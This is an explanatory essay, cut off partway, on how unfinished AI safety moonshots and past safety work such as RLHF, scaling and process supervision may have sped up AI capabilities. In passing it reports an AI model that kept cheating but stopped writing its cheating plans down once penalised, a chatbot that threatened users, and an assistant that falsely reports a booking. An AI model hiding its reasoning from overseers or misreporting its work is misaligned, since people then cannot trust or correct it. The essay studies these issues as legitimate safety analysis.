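# How Failed or Partial AI Safety Moonshots Can Speed Up AI Capabilities

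## What does it mean for a safety project to speed up AI?

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, whether through accidents, misuse, or people losing control of very capable systems. Much of it advances in small steps, such as a better test for dishonest answers or a filter that stops dangerous requests. Other projects, called moonshots, spend years pursuing one very large success that they have a small chance of achieving. A moonshot that stops partway may leave behind tools and ideas that make AI more capable without making it safer, and the world could then be worse off than if nobody had started it.

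Four kinds of moonshot matter most here. Whole brain emulation would produce a computer program that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Its supporters hope that people could trust such a mind more readily than an artificial one. Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematical proofs to show that a system meets a stated specification, and the ambitious version would extend such proofs to powerful AI. Other researchers want to build a world model, a representation that predicts how an environment will respond to events or actions, so that people can see what an AI system's plan would do before anyone carries it out. Automated alignment research would have AI systems do much of the work of making AI safe, in the hope that safety research could keep pace with AI progress.

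### Alignment and capabilities

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Capabilities are what an AI system can do, whatever goals it serves. The two are distinct in principle, like honesty and cleverness in a person, but they overlap in practice because people intend their AI systems to do good work, and a system that does better work also comes closer to what people intend.

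Suppose a woman asks the assistant on her phone to book a table for a family dinner, and it books a bar that does not admit children. She would say that it did not do what she meant. An engineer could also say that it lacked knowledge, since it failed to connect "family" with the bar's age limit. Training that fixes this will probably give the assistant a better grasp of what people mean and how the world works, which is useful for any purpose, including planning a fraud. If the assistant instead finds no free table and reports a booking anyway, knowing more about restaurants would not fix the problem. So failing to do what people want is different from lacking knowledge, but many of the faults that people want to fix involve both.

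*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) illustrates the side effect with three models. A researcher starts with model A and wants a higher score on a safety test. Models B and C both get the higher score, but B is otherwise no more able than A, while C is also better at tasks in general. The paper calls C's extra ability a "capabilities externality". A plainer term is capability spillover, a gain in AI capabilities that a safety project causes without aiming for it. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that nobody can tell from the safety score whether C is more dangerous than A, because greater ability helps a system both avoid mistakes and do damage. For example, language models that reason better avoid harmful answers more often but may also deceive people more skilfully, according to the textbook chapter *Safety and General Capabilities*.

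A single safety goal can involve both safety and capabilities progress. Hendrycks and Mazeika, for example, split truthfulness into accuracy (being right), calibration (being as confident as the evidence warrants) and honesty (asserting only what the model holds to be true). Raising accuracy is ordinary capabilities research, so they advise researchers who want a clear safety gain to work on calibration and honesty.

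They also recommend measuring both progress on the safety goal and something that tracks general ability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. They tried this on anomaly detection, the task of spotting inputs unlike anything a model met in training. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to detect anomalies better too, so part of the safety gain came from general capability. Some methods nonetheless improved detection without a substantial rise in accuracy, which is decent evidence that researchers can sometimes get the safety gain alone. This evidence is less applicable to moonshots, because their spillover may be software or an idea that somebody else builds into a different system years later, and tests on the original project wouldn't detect that.

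Safety researchers have handled the problem in different ways. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), a paper on testing models that outperform people, states that the researchers deliberately removed every capabilities idea before publishing. They accept that later attempts to make models pass their tests could improve capabilities, though they think this is no likelier for their paper than for other work on evaluation. The researchers who wrote *The Expertise Problem* (2022) had less room to leave out such ideas because they aimed to improve reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward outputs that people prefer. They wanted RLHF to work better on hard-to-specify tasks such as alignment research, and they acknowledged that better versions might also hasten the danger from advanced AI.

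### Why an earlier arrival counts as a harm

Many safety researchers consider it harmful when a spillover speeds up AI progress, because if advanced AI arrives a month sooner, there is one less month to prepare for it.

When a safety project speeds up AI, the most direct loss is time for safety research. Dario Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. The Indian Express, in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, quotes his view that even "an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the chance that something goes seriously wrong. Eli Lifland (2026), who writes for the AI Futures Project, agrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that more time would help, but thinks a year or two is far too little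 and that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

Law is slower still. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. He notes that over four years, AI models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A legislature can easily spend four years on one bill.

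The public also needs time, because hospitals, banks and power companies have to fix vulnerable software before AI systems that can exploit it become common. According to the Indian Express, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months, sufficiently powerful misaligned agents could create lasting botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one well-placed person's forecast and may be wrong, but if it is even roughly right, a few months matter a good deal to the people making the repairs.

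Others dispute that faster AI is bad on balance. For example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that for people alive now, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

### How much sooner, and would others have done it anyway?

The harm a safety project does by speeding up AI depends on its counterfactual speed-up, which is how much sooner a capability arrives than it would have without the project. This speed-up depends heavily on replaceability, the extent to which others would soon have done the same work anyway. Knowing that a project contributed to AI is therefore not enough to tell how much harm it did.

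Suppose a safety team publishes a training method in January that other laboratories would have found in October. The method arrives nine months early, but it speeds up advanced AI by much less, because advanced AI also depends on chips, data, money and many other methods. If the method makes the whole field progress 1% faster during those nine months, advanced AI arrives a little under three days earlier (1% of about 274 days). An observer who saw only that every laboratory now uses the method would badly overestimate the harm. They could also underestimate it, because a method that opens a line of work nobody else was pursuing might bring AI forward by much more than its first uses suggest.

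Replaceability applies to safety gains as well. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask that safety research improve safety more than would have happened by default, and by that standard a moonshot deserves no credit for a result that somebody else was about to reach. They apply the same reasoning to researchers who say they must advance capabilities in order to study safety. Plenty of people already advance capabilities, they reply, so safety researchers can wait for the results and use them. This reply is sound, but it also implies, though they don't say so, that a small addition to capabilities work from a safety team does little harm, because it mostly displaces what others would have done.

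This may be part of why many alignment researchers tolerate some spillover. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that the alignment researchers surveyed generally disagreed that alignment research with some probability of advancing capabilities should not be done. That statement covers even a slight chance of spillover, so researchers could reject it and still worry about a large one.

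The effect of a moonshot on AI progress is harder to judge than that of ordinary safety work. Funders often choose moonshots because few other people are working on them, so few others would soon have produced the same tools. But tools that turn out to be valuable for AI tend to attract companies with far more money than any safety project, and those companies might have built them anyway. Which consideration matters more depends on the project.

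### Differential technological development

If time matters this much, the order in which technologies arrive matters too. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom argued that nobody can reliably prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because too many independent powers could build it. But people can influence how fast each technology develops, and perhaps which comes first. He called the resulting policy differential technological development. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, for instance, vaccines, protective gear and sensors should come before biological weapons. His 2019 wording, reproduced in the explainer *Differential technological development*, puts particular weight on existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

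Bostrom's paper also contains an early case for one of the moonshots. He thought that developing advanced nanotechnology before superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would do little to make superintelligence safer, with one main exception. If it matters that superintelligence come from uploading, his word for whole brain emulation, nanotechnology would help by making uploading much easier.

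Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into a proposal for governments and research funders. Their model is climate policy, which advances low-emission technologies in order to limit the damage from older ones. When Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, published the peer-reviewed version, they kept the idea and changed its name. In a summary of the work, Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish four categories of technology:

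- Risk-increasing technologies harm society gradually or could cause a catastrophe.
- Safety technologies reduce the harm by modifying a risk-increasing technology. Alignment methods fit here.
- Defensive technologies reduce the harm and leave the risk-increasing technology as it is. Proving that a power grid's software has no exploitable flaw would be an example.
- Substitute technologies give similar benefits with less risk. Supporters of whole brain emulation hope that it could play this part for AI.

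They add that the policy works only if people can foresee a technology's effects and change its timing, and they find that both are sometimes possible. Foreseeing the effects is harder for moonshots, because the four categories describe technologies that work, and a half-built one may belong in a different category from the finished version. A complete brain emulation might be a substitute for AI, while a good model of how one part of the brain learns might simply be a better way to build AI.

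### Three outcomes

A moonshot fully succeeds if it reaches its safety goal, partially succeeds if it falls short but leaves tools or knowledge that other people can use, and fails if it falls short and leaves nothing of use to anyone. By these definitions, a project that its funders abandon can still be a partial success. The concern about spillover is mainly about partial successes.

The three outcomes are not necessarily ordered from best to worst. The safety benefit of a moonshot often comes only at the end. For example, a proof that covers half of a system guarantees little about the whole. But the spillover can come throughout the project, because each new tool is useful for something as soon as it exists.

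The table below gives an invented example of how a safety project could change the probability of catastrophe, measured in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). A positive net effect means that catastrophe becomes less likely. The example assumes that advanced AI arrives one month sooner whether the project finishes or stops partway, and that each month of speed-up raises the probability of catastrophe by 10 basis points.

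| Outcome | Probability | Safety gain | Harm from speed-up | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full success | 10% | 100 | 10 | +90 |
| Partial success | 40% | 1 | 10 | −9 |
| Failure | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Full success has a large net benefit, partial success does net harm, and failure wastes only money and effort. The project's expected value before it starts is the sum of each net effect multiplied by its probability: 0.10 × 90 − 0.40 × 9 = 5.4 basis points. On these numbers the project is still worth doing, but its value is only about half the 10.4 basis points estimated from the safety gains alone.

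A project's expected effect can change sign even if the payoff of each outcome stays the same. Suppose the chance of full success falls to 3% and the chance of partial success rises to 47%. The safety gains alone still come to about 3.5 basis points, so a funder who looked only at them would see a modest but good project. Counting the speed-up brings the total to −1.5 basis points. With these payoffs, the project does good on average only if full success is more than a tenth as likely as partial success.

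The partial-success row is also the easiest to get wrong. If the unfinished work had improved safety by 15 basis points instead of 1, the row would be +5 and none of the three outcomes would do harm. If the improvement stayed at 1 basis point but other people had been about to build most of the same tools, the project would have brought AI forward by only six days and the row would be −1.

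## Has safety research sped up AI before?

Safety researchers have sped up AI at least once, and they still argue about how much. The best-documented case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which people worried about AI risk developed and OpenAI later used to build ChatGPT. The case shows how a safety result becomes a commercial product, and how hard it is to measure the effect even several years later. It can't show what happens when an ambitious project stops halfway, because RLHF was ordinary research, not a moonshot. A small team set out to show that the method could work and did so within months.

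### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for good results. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. But nobody knows how to write a scoring rule for scrambling an egg well or giving a helpful answer, and a system trained on a crude score often learns to raise the score without doing what people wanted.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got around this by having people watch two clips of a simulated robot or a game-playing agent, each one or two seconds long, and pick the better one. The researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. It gives every clip a score, and the probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring clip is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives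 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Chess ratings predict the winner of a game in much the same way. The robot or agent then learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model's score as its reward.

The reward model can score far more behaviour than any person has time to watch. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did, and most tasks took between fifteen minutes and five hours of a non-expert's time. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in code. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that others had already tried the basic approach on simpler problems. Their contribution was to make it work with modern deep learning.

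*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) applied the method to GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released in 2020. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of internet text, which is different from doing what a user asks. When the researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time, it replied with three requests for other stories. InstructGPT, their retrained version, wrote the story.

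About 40 contractors wrote sample answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate, and then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives the reward model 36 comparisons to learn from. During reinforcement learning, the researchers penalised the model for straying too far from the version trained only by imitation, because it could otherwise find answers that the reward model overrates.

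The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. The reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones.

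The InstructGPT paper was safety research, but its commercial value was clear to any company selling a language model. A test for capability spillover probably wouldn't have flagged the paper. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to check whether their method also raises general ability, and the first version of InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. A change to the training recovered much of the loss. RLHF mostly made GPT-3's existing abilities easier to use rather than adding new ones, but that can speed up AI just as well by bringing in customers and investors.

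### Was RLHF worth $10 billion to capabilities research?

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 set off an AI "arms race" between companies, according to the wiki *Timeline of AI safety*. Paul Christiano had started OpenAI's work on RLHF, and some people in AI safety thought he had done harm. Two months after the release, he defended the work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023).

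Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, had never expected it to make very capable AI safe. People can't reliably judge actions whose consequences they don't understand, and a system might behave well until it was too late to stop it. But RLHF learns from expensive human judgments, as do the more ambitious methods that interested him, such as having AI systems debate each other before a human judge. Most machine learning researchers he talked to thought this was impractical. He hoped RLHF would prove them wrong and let people start on the harder problems.

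On the harm, Christiano argued that RLHF had mattered little to revenue so far, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed it anyway once it did matter. He added that safety researchers were a small share of the people improving AI, and that most weren't trying to do it quickly. He thought holding the method back might even backfire, since people would underestimate AI for longer and progress would then come more abruptly. In a later footnote, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up progress between 2017 and 2020 by a few tenths of a percent. Three tenths of a percent of four years is a little over four days, which fits his guess that he had brought powerful AI forward by "a few days".

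The best-known reply in the comments came from Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Christiano had published. He thought RLHF was roughly the only important difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. In his view, ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. He compared the effect to adding about $10 billion of investment in capabilities research, and attributed most of it to RLHF. He also doubted that others would soon have done the work, since the only other AI company he knew of with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded.

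Christiano called Habryka's $10 billion figure unreasonable, but they came closer to agreeing once they had defined their terms. Habryka was counting all investment in AI in 2023, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted that an increase of this size was plausible. He had also objected that if every product got this much credit, the total would far exceed the actual change in investment. He withdrew part of that objection because the effects of independent causes partly cancel out. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion.

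Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about how much ChatGPT sped up AI. Christiano estimated that advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later without it, while Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, partly because he thought the money ChatGPT attracted went more directly into building very capable AI than most AI investment does. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which implies at least four to eight weeks. How much the safety researchers sped up AI also depends on how much later someone else would have developed RLHF, which these figures don't account for.

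### What happened after ChatGPT

Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF was already doubtful when he made it. In the InstructGPT experiments, the contractors preferred the RLHF-trained model to the imitation-trained version about 73% of the time. Meta's researchers later reported mixed evidence. In May 2023, they trained a model called LIMA to imitate 1,000 carefully chosen answers, and raters judged its answers at least as good as those of text-davinci-003, an RLHF-trained OpenAI model, 65% of the time. Two months later, Meta's Llama 2 team used more than a million human comparisons and credited RLHF with much of the model's writing ability. Most leading chatbots have since been trained on human or AI preferences in some form, which suggests that companies think the extra step is worth paying for.

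RLHF may matter more for preventing bad answers than for producing good ones. Habryka pointed to the chatbot Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, which insulted and threatened some users. An outsider had guessed that Microsoft skipped RLHF, and on that basis Habryka took the chatbot's behavior as a sign that chatbots need RLHF to be commercially viable. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly. The case is weak evidence unless we know how Microsoft trained the chatbot, but companies care a lot about avoiding embarrassing answers, and a comparison of average answer quality would understate how much that matters.

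It's also unclear how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF and how much from its interface. For most of 2022, OpenAI sold developers models that followed instructions but had not been trained with full RLHF, and these set off no comparable boom. Its first model trained with full RLHF, text-davinci-003, came out only two days before ChatGPT, too late to show whether it would have become popular without a chat window. ChatGPT was also free and needed no technical knowledge. UBS analysts estimated that it had about 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

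The hardest question is whether others would soon have done the same work. Other groups were certainly close to the same goal. Google's researchers had trained a model called FLAN to follow instructions in 2021, though 78% of the time the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 trained on the FLAN data. But Habryka was right that the people using RLHF itself came from a small circle. DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow with RLHF in 2022, and Geoffrey Irving, one of the senior researchers on it, had previously led OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models.

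Christiano thought John Schulman would have developed RLHF or something just as good anyway. Schulman led the creation of ChatGPT, according to the listing for the podcast interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety and might have listened to a warning. Schulman later moved to Anthropic, saying he wanted to focus on alignment, then left within a year for a new AI company, so his career doesn't settle their disagreement. Meta released Llama 2 eight months after ChatGPT, which shows that a rich company could copy RLHF quickly once it had seen the results, but not when Meta would have tried it unprompted.

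Investment figures give mixed support to the $10 billion claim. Habryka expected most of the extra money to be spent inside Google. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported capital spending of $31.5 billion in 2022, $32.3 billion in 2023 and $52.5 billion in 2024. The total barely rose in 2023, though Google may have moved money from offices to computing. Stanford's *AI Index* for 2024 reported that private investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023 to $25.2 billion, while private investment in AI as a whole fell. This fits Habryka's view that money moved toward the most capable systems. But the largest single deal was Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, reportedly worth $10 billion, and the press had reported talks between the companies before ChatGPT came out.

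The $10 billion estimate of ChatGPT's effect on investment is believable for 2023 and may be too low for later years. The claim that RLHF caused most of that effect has much less support, and the safety researchers' share is even smaller if others would have done the same work within a year or two. The most likely speed-up seems to be between a few days and a few weeks, which is more than Christiano's estimate for his own work and less than Habryka's for ChatGPT.

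### Scaling inside OpenAI's safety team

Christiano thought the strongest case against safety researchers concerned their role in training large language models, and that RLHF mattered less. Anthropic's founders, many of whom had worked at OpenAI, have since described that role. In a conversation Anthropic published in December 2024, Dario Amodei said the whole reason for building larger models was that the existing ones weren't smart enough for RLHF. Chris Olah, another founder, added that the work happened within the safety team Amodei had started at OpenAI. The team thought forecasting AI progress would make people take them, and safety, more seriously.

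Their forecasts came from experiments on scaling, which means making models larger and training them on more data with more computation. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as model size, data and computation each increase. Researchers could therefore train several small models and estimate how good a much larger one would be. Such estimates are useful for predicting when AI might become dangerous, but they're equally useful to a company deciding whether to spend millions of dollars on a larger model, because they make the result much less uncertain. A few months later, OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2.

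The founders' account is a recollection, and because they now sell large language models, they have some reason to present the early work as safety work. Some of the main ingredients also came from outside safety work. Christiano noted that Google's language researchers invented the transformer, the design behind these models, and that Alec Radford's work at OpenAI on training it to predict text had nothing to do with alignment. Researchers at Baidu, a Chinese technology company, reported similar scaling curves in 2017.

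Even so, this work probably sped up AI more than RLHF did. Google had the money and the transformer but at first chose not to scale up language models aggressively, which suggests that nobody else was about to build GPT-3. ChatGPT also depended on GPT-3, so its effects are partly due to scaling. Habryka himself guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had increased total investment more than ChatGPT had.

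Whether this counts as spillover is debatable, since Amodei's team deliberately built more capable models to test safety methods on. Perhaps the lesson is that people who need powerful AI for safety research have a reason to build it sooner.

### Rewarding each step of the reasoning

A third case began with the safety worry that a capable AI system trained only on results may reach them in ways people wouldn't approve of. Such training, called outcome supervision, rewards a correct final answer even if the model made two mistakes that cancel out. Process supervision instead rewards each step that people have checked and found sound.

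In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on final answers with feedback on reasoning steps, using school maths word problems. Both led to similar numbers of correct answers, but feedback on the steps led to sounder reasoning. In their best results, 3.4% of the solutions with correct answers contained faulty reasoning, down from 14.0% in the best earlier results.

A year later, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found that process supervision also improved the answers. They collected about 800,000 human judgments of individual steps in solutions to competition maths problems and used them to train a reward model, which then picked the best of many solutions a model had written to each problem. The chosen solution was correct 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% when the reward model was trained only on final answers. Researchers call the performance a system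 loses by being made safer its alignment tax, and OpenAI described process supervision as having a negative one. Companies will adopt a safety method that also improves performance, which is a concern for anyone worried about speeding up AI.

Later reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, look like a natural result of this research. OpenAI released the first widely known one, o1, in September 2024, and o1's credits list Lightman and at least three of his co-authors among the main contributors. OpenAI said it trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning but did not say whether the rewards depended on individual steps.

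The clearest evidence that reasoning models don't need rewards for individual steps comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In January 2025 it released R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 on several maths and coding tests. DeepSeek rewarded the model mainly for correct final answers, which a program could check. It had also tried rewarding steps but gave up, because steps were hard to define and to judge automatically, and the model learned to exploit the reward.

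Safety researchers have also become wary of rewarding the reasoning itself. In March 2025, an OpenAI team that included Bowen Baker, one of Lightman's co-authors, reported that when they penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat, it often kept cheating but stopped writing the plans down. They advised developers not to train a model's written reasoning too strongly, so that people can still learn from reading it.

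Process supervision therefore seems to have contributed some of the people and experience behind reasoning models, and early evidence that training on reasoning works, but probably not the main training method. How much sooner o1 arrived as a result is unknown, but the difference was probably small, since DeepSeek reached a similar result with a different reward.

### Should safety researchers keep their results to themselves?

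Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, argued in 2024 that advances in safety and alignment almost always bring advanced AI sooner. If a method makes AI do what users and developers want, companies can release products and build their own tools faster. An obedient coding assistant will also help someone who is building an unsafe AI. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, likewise argues that much alignment work, though well-intentioned, speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities.

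Critch did not conclude that the research is bad. He was glad OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly, because it showed the public what was coming, and he thought earlier AI could sometimes be safer. If AI arrives late, for example, a large stock of computing power may already be available, and its abilities might then jump. He advised researchers to think about who will use a result and for what. That is sensible, but "almost always" describes only the direction of the effect, and an effect of a few hours matters far less than one of a few weeks.

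In November 2018, Nate Soares announced that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley nonprofit he directed, would keep most new results private unless it saw a specific reason to publish them. MIRI studies the theory of aligning very capable AI. It wanted to clear up basic confusions about how minds and goals work, and Soares thought that such an understanding might also help people build more capable AI. He also said that some researchers had been avoiding certain ideas because they hadn't yet considered whether publishing them would be dangerous, and that they reported thinking more freely in closed meetings.

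Two years later, MIRI reported that the private research it had pursued since 2017 had largely failed and that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. By early 2024, MIRI had made policy and public communication its priorities. It had kept publishing some theoretical work in the meantime, so its research was never entirely secret.

It is hard for outsiders to tell whether the policy did any good. If the private research produced nothing that would have helped AI companies, secrecy prevented no harm and kept others from checking the work or learning from its failure. If the research produced something useful, the policy may have worked. The policy would have made little difference in the other cases, because the researchers behind RLHF and process supervision worked at companies that could use a method without publishing it.

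### What carries over to moonshots

RLHF looks more like part of a moonshot if the project includes everything Christiano hoped to build on it. He expected more ambitious methods, such as debate, to start giving interesting results with a fairly small version of GPT-3, and later admitted that his estimate of the necessary size was off by a factor of about a hundred. The first stage worked and became a product, while the stages that might have made very capable AI safe fell behind. In his view, the best argument against the early work was that he could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that suited smaller models. The ambitions continued with Jan Leike, who worked on both the 2017 paper and InstructGPT and later helped lead Superalignment, OpenAI's attempt to automate alignment research.

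Funders may also judge an unfinished project before its effect on capabilities is visible. In 2017, RLHF could teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which had almost no commercial value. It became more valuable five years later, when OpenAI had a language model and customers who wanted it to follow instructions. A funder who reviewed the project in 2018 would have found no spillover into capabilities. Similarly, a partial brain map or a library of proofs might look harmless when funding ends and become valuable only when another technology can use it.

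A funder can't infer from these cases how often safety projects speed up AI. People discuss RLHF and scaling because they turned out to be valuable, while hundreds of other safety papers have probably had no noticeable effect on capabilities. RLHF and scaling also spread easily, since a company could read a paper and copy the method within months. Some moonshots would instead leave behind laboratory equipment or biological data that take years to turn into working software.

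A moonshot may also have a different balance of benefit and harm than RLHF did. The same RLHF training made chatbots more useful and less prone to false or abusive answers, so some of the safety gain arrived with the capabilities spillover. With a moonshot, the spillover may come first and the safety gain only at the end, if at all.

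## Why might a half-finished brain emulation help AI more than safety?

An emulated brain becomes trustworthy only when it is nearly complete, but pieces of it could be useful to AI developers long before then. This is the main argument against funding whole brain emulation as a safety project, and some people who make it would be delighted to see a finished emulation. They have a strong case that a partial emulation would do little for safety, but a weaker case that it would help AI a lot.

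### Why people want emulated minds

Developers have to train values into an AI system, and they can't easily check whether the training worked. An emulated person would have human values from the start, because researchers would copy them along with the brain. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, adds that people have long experience of understanding human minds, so they might notice if something was wrong with an emulation. Researchers would also probably emulate a roundworm before a human, which would give society some warning.

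Many supporters want emulations to do safety research. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* examines a plan from David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, to copy human alignment researchers and run the copies faster than the originals. Others hope that an emulated person could improve their own mind and then prevent anyone from building dangerous AI.

Some people doubt that even a finished emulation would help safety. 80,000 Hours notes that human motives might not survive in a strange digital environment, and that humans can already be selfish and cruel. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* calls the safety case weak, arguing that emulations aren't obviously more trustworthy than AI and are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at mental work. The worry about unfinished emulations applies even if a finished one would be as good as its supporters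 hope.

### What an emulation requires

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) describes how researchers would scan a brain automatically, decode its circuits, and run a simulation that matches the real brain one to one. The simulated brain would also need a virtual or real body.

The scan would produce a connectome, a map of the neurons in a brain and the connections between them. Mapping a human brain would be an enormous job because it has about 86 billion neurons. An emulation also needs rules for how each neuron responds to a signal and how that response changes with experience, and the map doesn't fully show either. With only the rules for responding to signals, an emulated woman might be able to finish her sentence, but she wouldn't remember the conversation the next day.

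Biologists published a wiring map of a roundworm's roughly 300 neurons in 1986, but nobody has yet turned it into a program that reproduces everything the worm does. Davy Deng, a doctoral student interviewed by MIT's McGovern Institute, still considers a small worm the most promising place to start. Neuroscientists have no agreed standard for when an emulation is good enough. The philosopher Saad (2025) describes progress toward detailed emulations of the human brain as modest compared with progress in AI, and thinks they may be decades away.

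### Technology coupling

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned that speeding up one technology may bring on another, which he called technology coupling. A country that learns to launch satellites, for example, has also learned most of what it needs to build a long-range missile. Bostrom argued that funders should judge coupled technologies together, because a desirable one may not be worth speeding up if a dangerous one is likely to come with it or before it.

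The feared byproduct of brain emulation research is neuromorphic AI, which borrows the brain's design principles without copying a particular brain, much as engineers used what they learned from birds' wings to build aeroplanes. A team trying to copy a brain may discover how the brain learns, and an AI company could use that principle before the copy is finished.

Bostrom thought neuromorphic AI would be the least safe route to human-level AI. Its design would be messier than that of an AI built from scratch, so people would find it harder to give it the values they wanted. It would also lack the compassion and other human values that a complete emulation would inherit.

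People concerned about AI risk had doubts about emulation before Bostrom's book. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, writes in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023) that they have traditionally seen getting emulation before other advanced AI as "desirable but unrealistic". He cites the report from the 2011 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, as an example. A judgement from 2011 predates modern deep learning, so it is poor evidence about which technology will come first, but the reasoning behind it has held up better. Byrnes argues that people who tried to emulate a brain would come to understand its learning methods, and that somebody would then use them to build AI before the emulation was ready.

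### Three routes to human-level AI

*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares emulation and neuromorphic AI with AI that programmers design from scratch. It plots expected safety against similarity to the human brain as a J-shaped curve. Safety falls at first, because a more brain-like system is messier and harder to align, then rises steeply near the end, because a very close copy also has a person's values. Neuromorphic AI is near the bottom of the J and emulation is at the top.

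Bostrom gave an argument for preferring AI built from scratch even if emulation is safer. Such AI would eventually be more powerful than any emulation, so somebody would build it anyway. If emulation came first, humanity would have to survive two dangerous transitions instead of one. Eth answered that emulated people could make the second transition much safer. The economist Robin Hanson has estimated that emulations might typically think about 1,000 times faster than humans, so they could do a year's thinking in less than nine hours. Eth also expected people to choose unusually intelligent and ethical volunteers for copying. He admitted that this might change once companies chose whom to copy for profit, and that fierce competition could make them careless.

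Eth agreed that work on emulation might bring neuromorphic AI first, but he thought people could push on a technology that emulation needs and neuromorphic AI doesn't. He suggested nanoscale neural probes, devices small enough to record what happens inside and between cells in a living brain. Much of the brain's computation happens at that scale. Neurons compute within their branches as well as in the cell body, and they influence one another through about 10 common chemicals and around 200 less common ones. An emulation would have to get these details right, whereas an engineer borrowing general principles could skip them, so better probes would help emulation more.

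Eth acknowledged that probes would also help neuromorphic AI overtake AI built from scratch. But he replied that neuromorphic AI and emulation would probably arrive close together, so a push could easily change their order, while AI built from scratch was likely to arrive at a quite different time. Suppose that AI built from scratch is due in 2040, neuromorphic AI in 2055 and emulation in 2058. If probes bring neuromorphic AI forward by five years and emulation by ten, emulation arrives in 2048, two years ahead of neuromorphic AI. AI built from scratch still comes first unless it is delayed past 2048.

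The reply assumes the probes are essential, which others dispute. In a 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom thought that many automated microscopes scanning preserved brains, together with laboratory experiments on neurons, might be enough. The progress of AI since 2017 is a bigger problem for the reply. Companies now have very capable systems that owe little to detailed brain data, so a new idea from neuroscience would probably go into those systems instead of a separate neuromorphic machine, and it could do harm without having to outcompete them. Recordings of living neurons as they learn are also exactly what someone trying to work out how the brain learns would want.

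### Partial emulations come first

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong in 2026, argues that emulation research is harmful by default. The author is almost certainly Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (TsviBT on LessWrong), because in the comments he links to TsviBT's notes and accepts a description as a coauthor of *Logical Induction*, a 2016 MIRI paper. He says that his opinions are mostly recent and that he is far from an expert in neuroscience.

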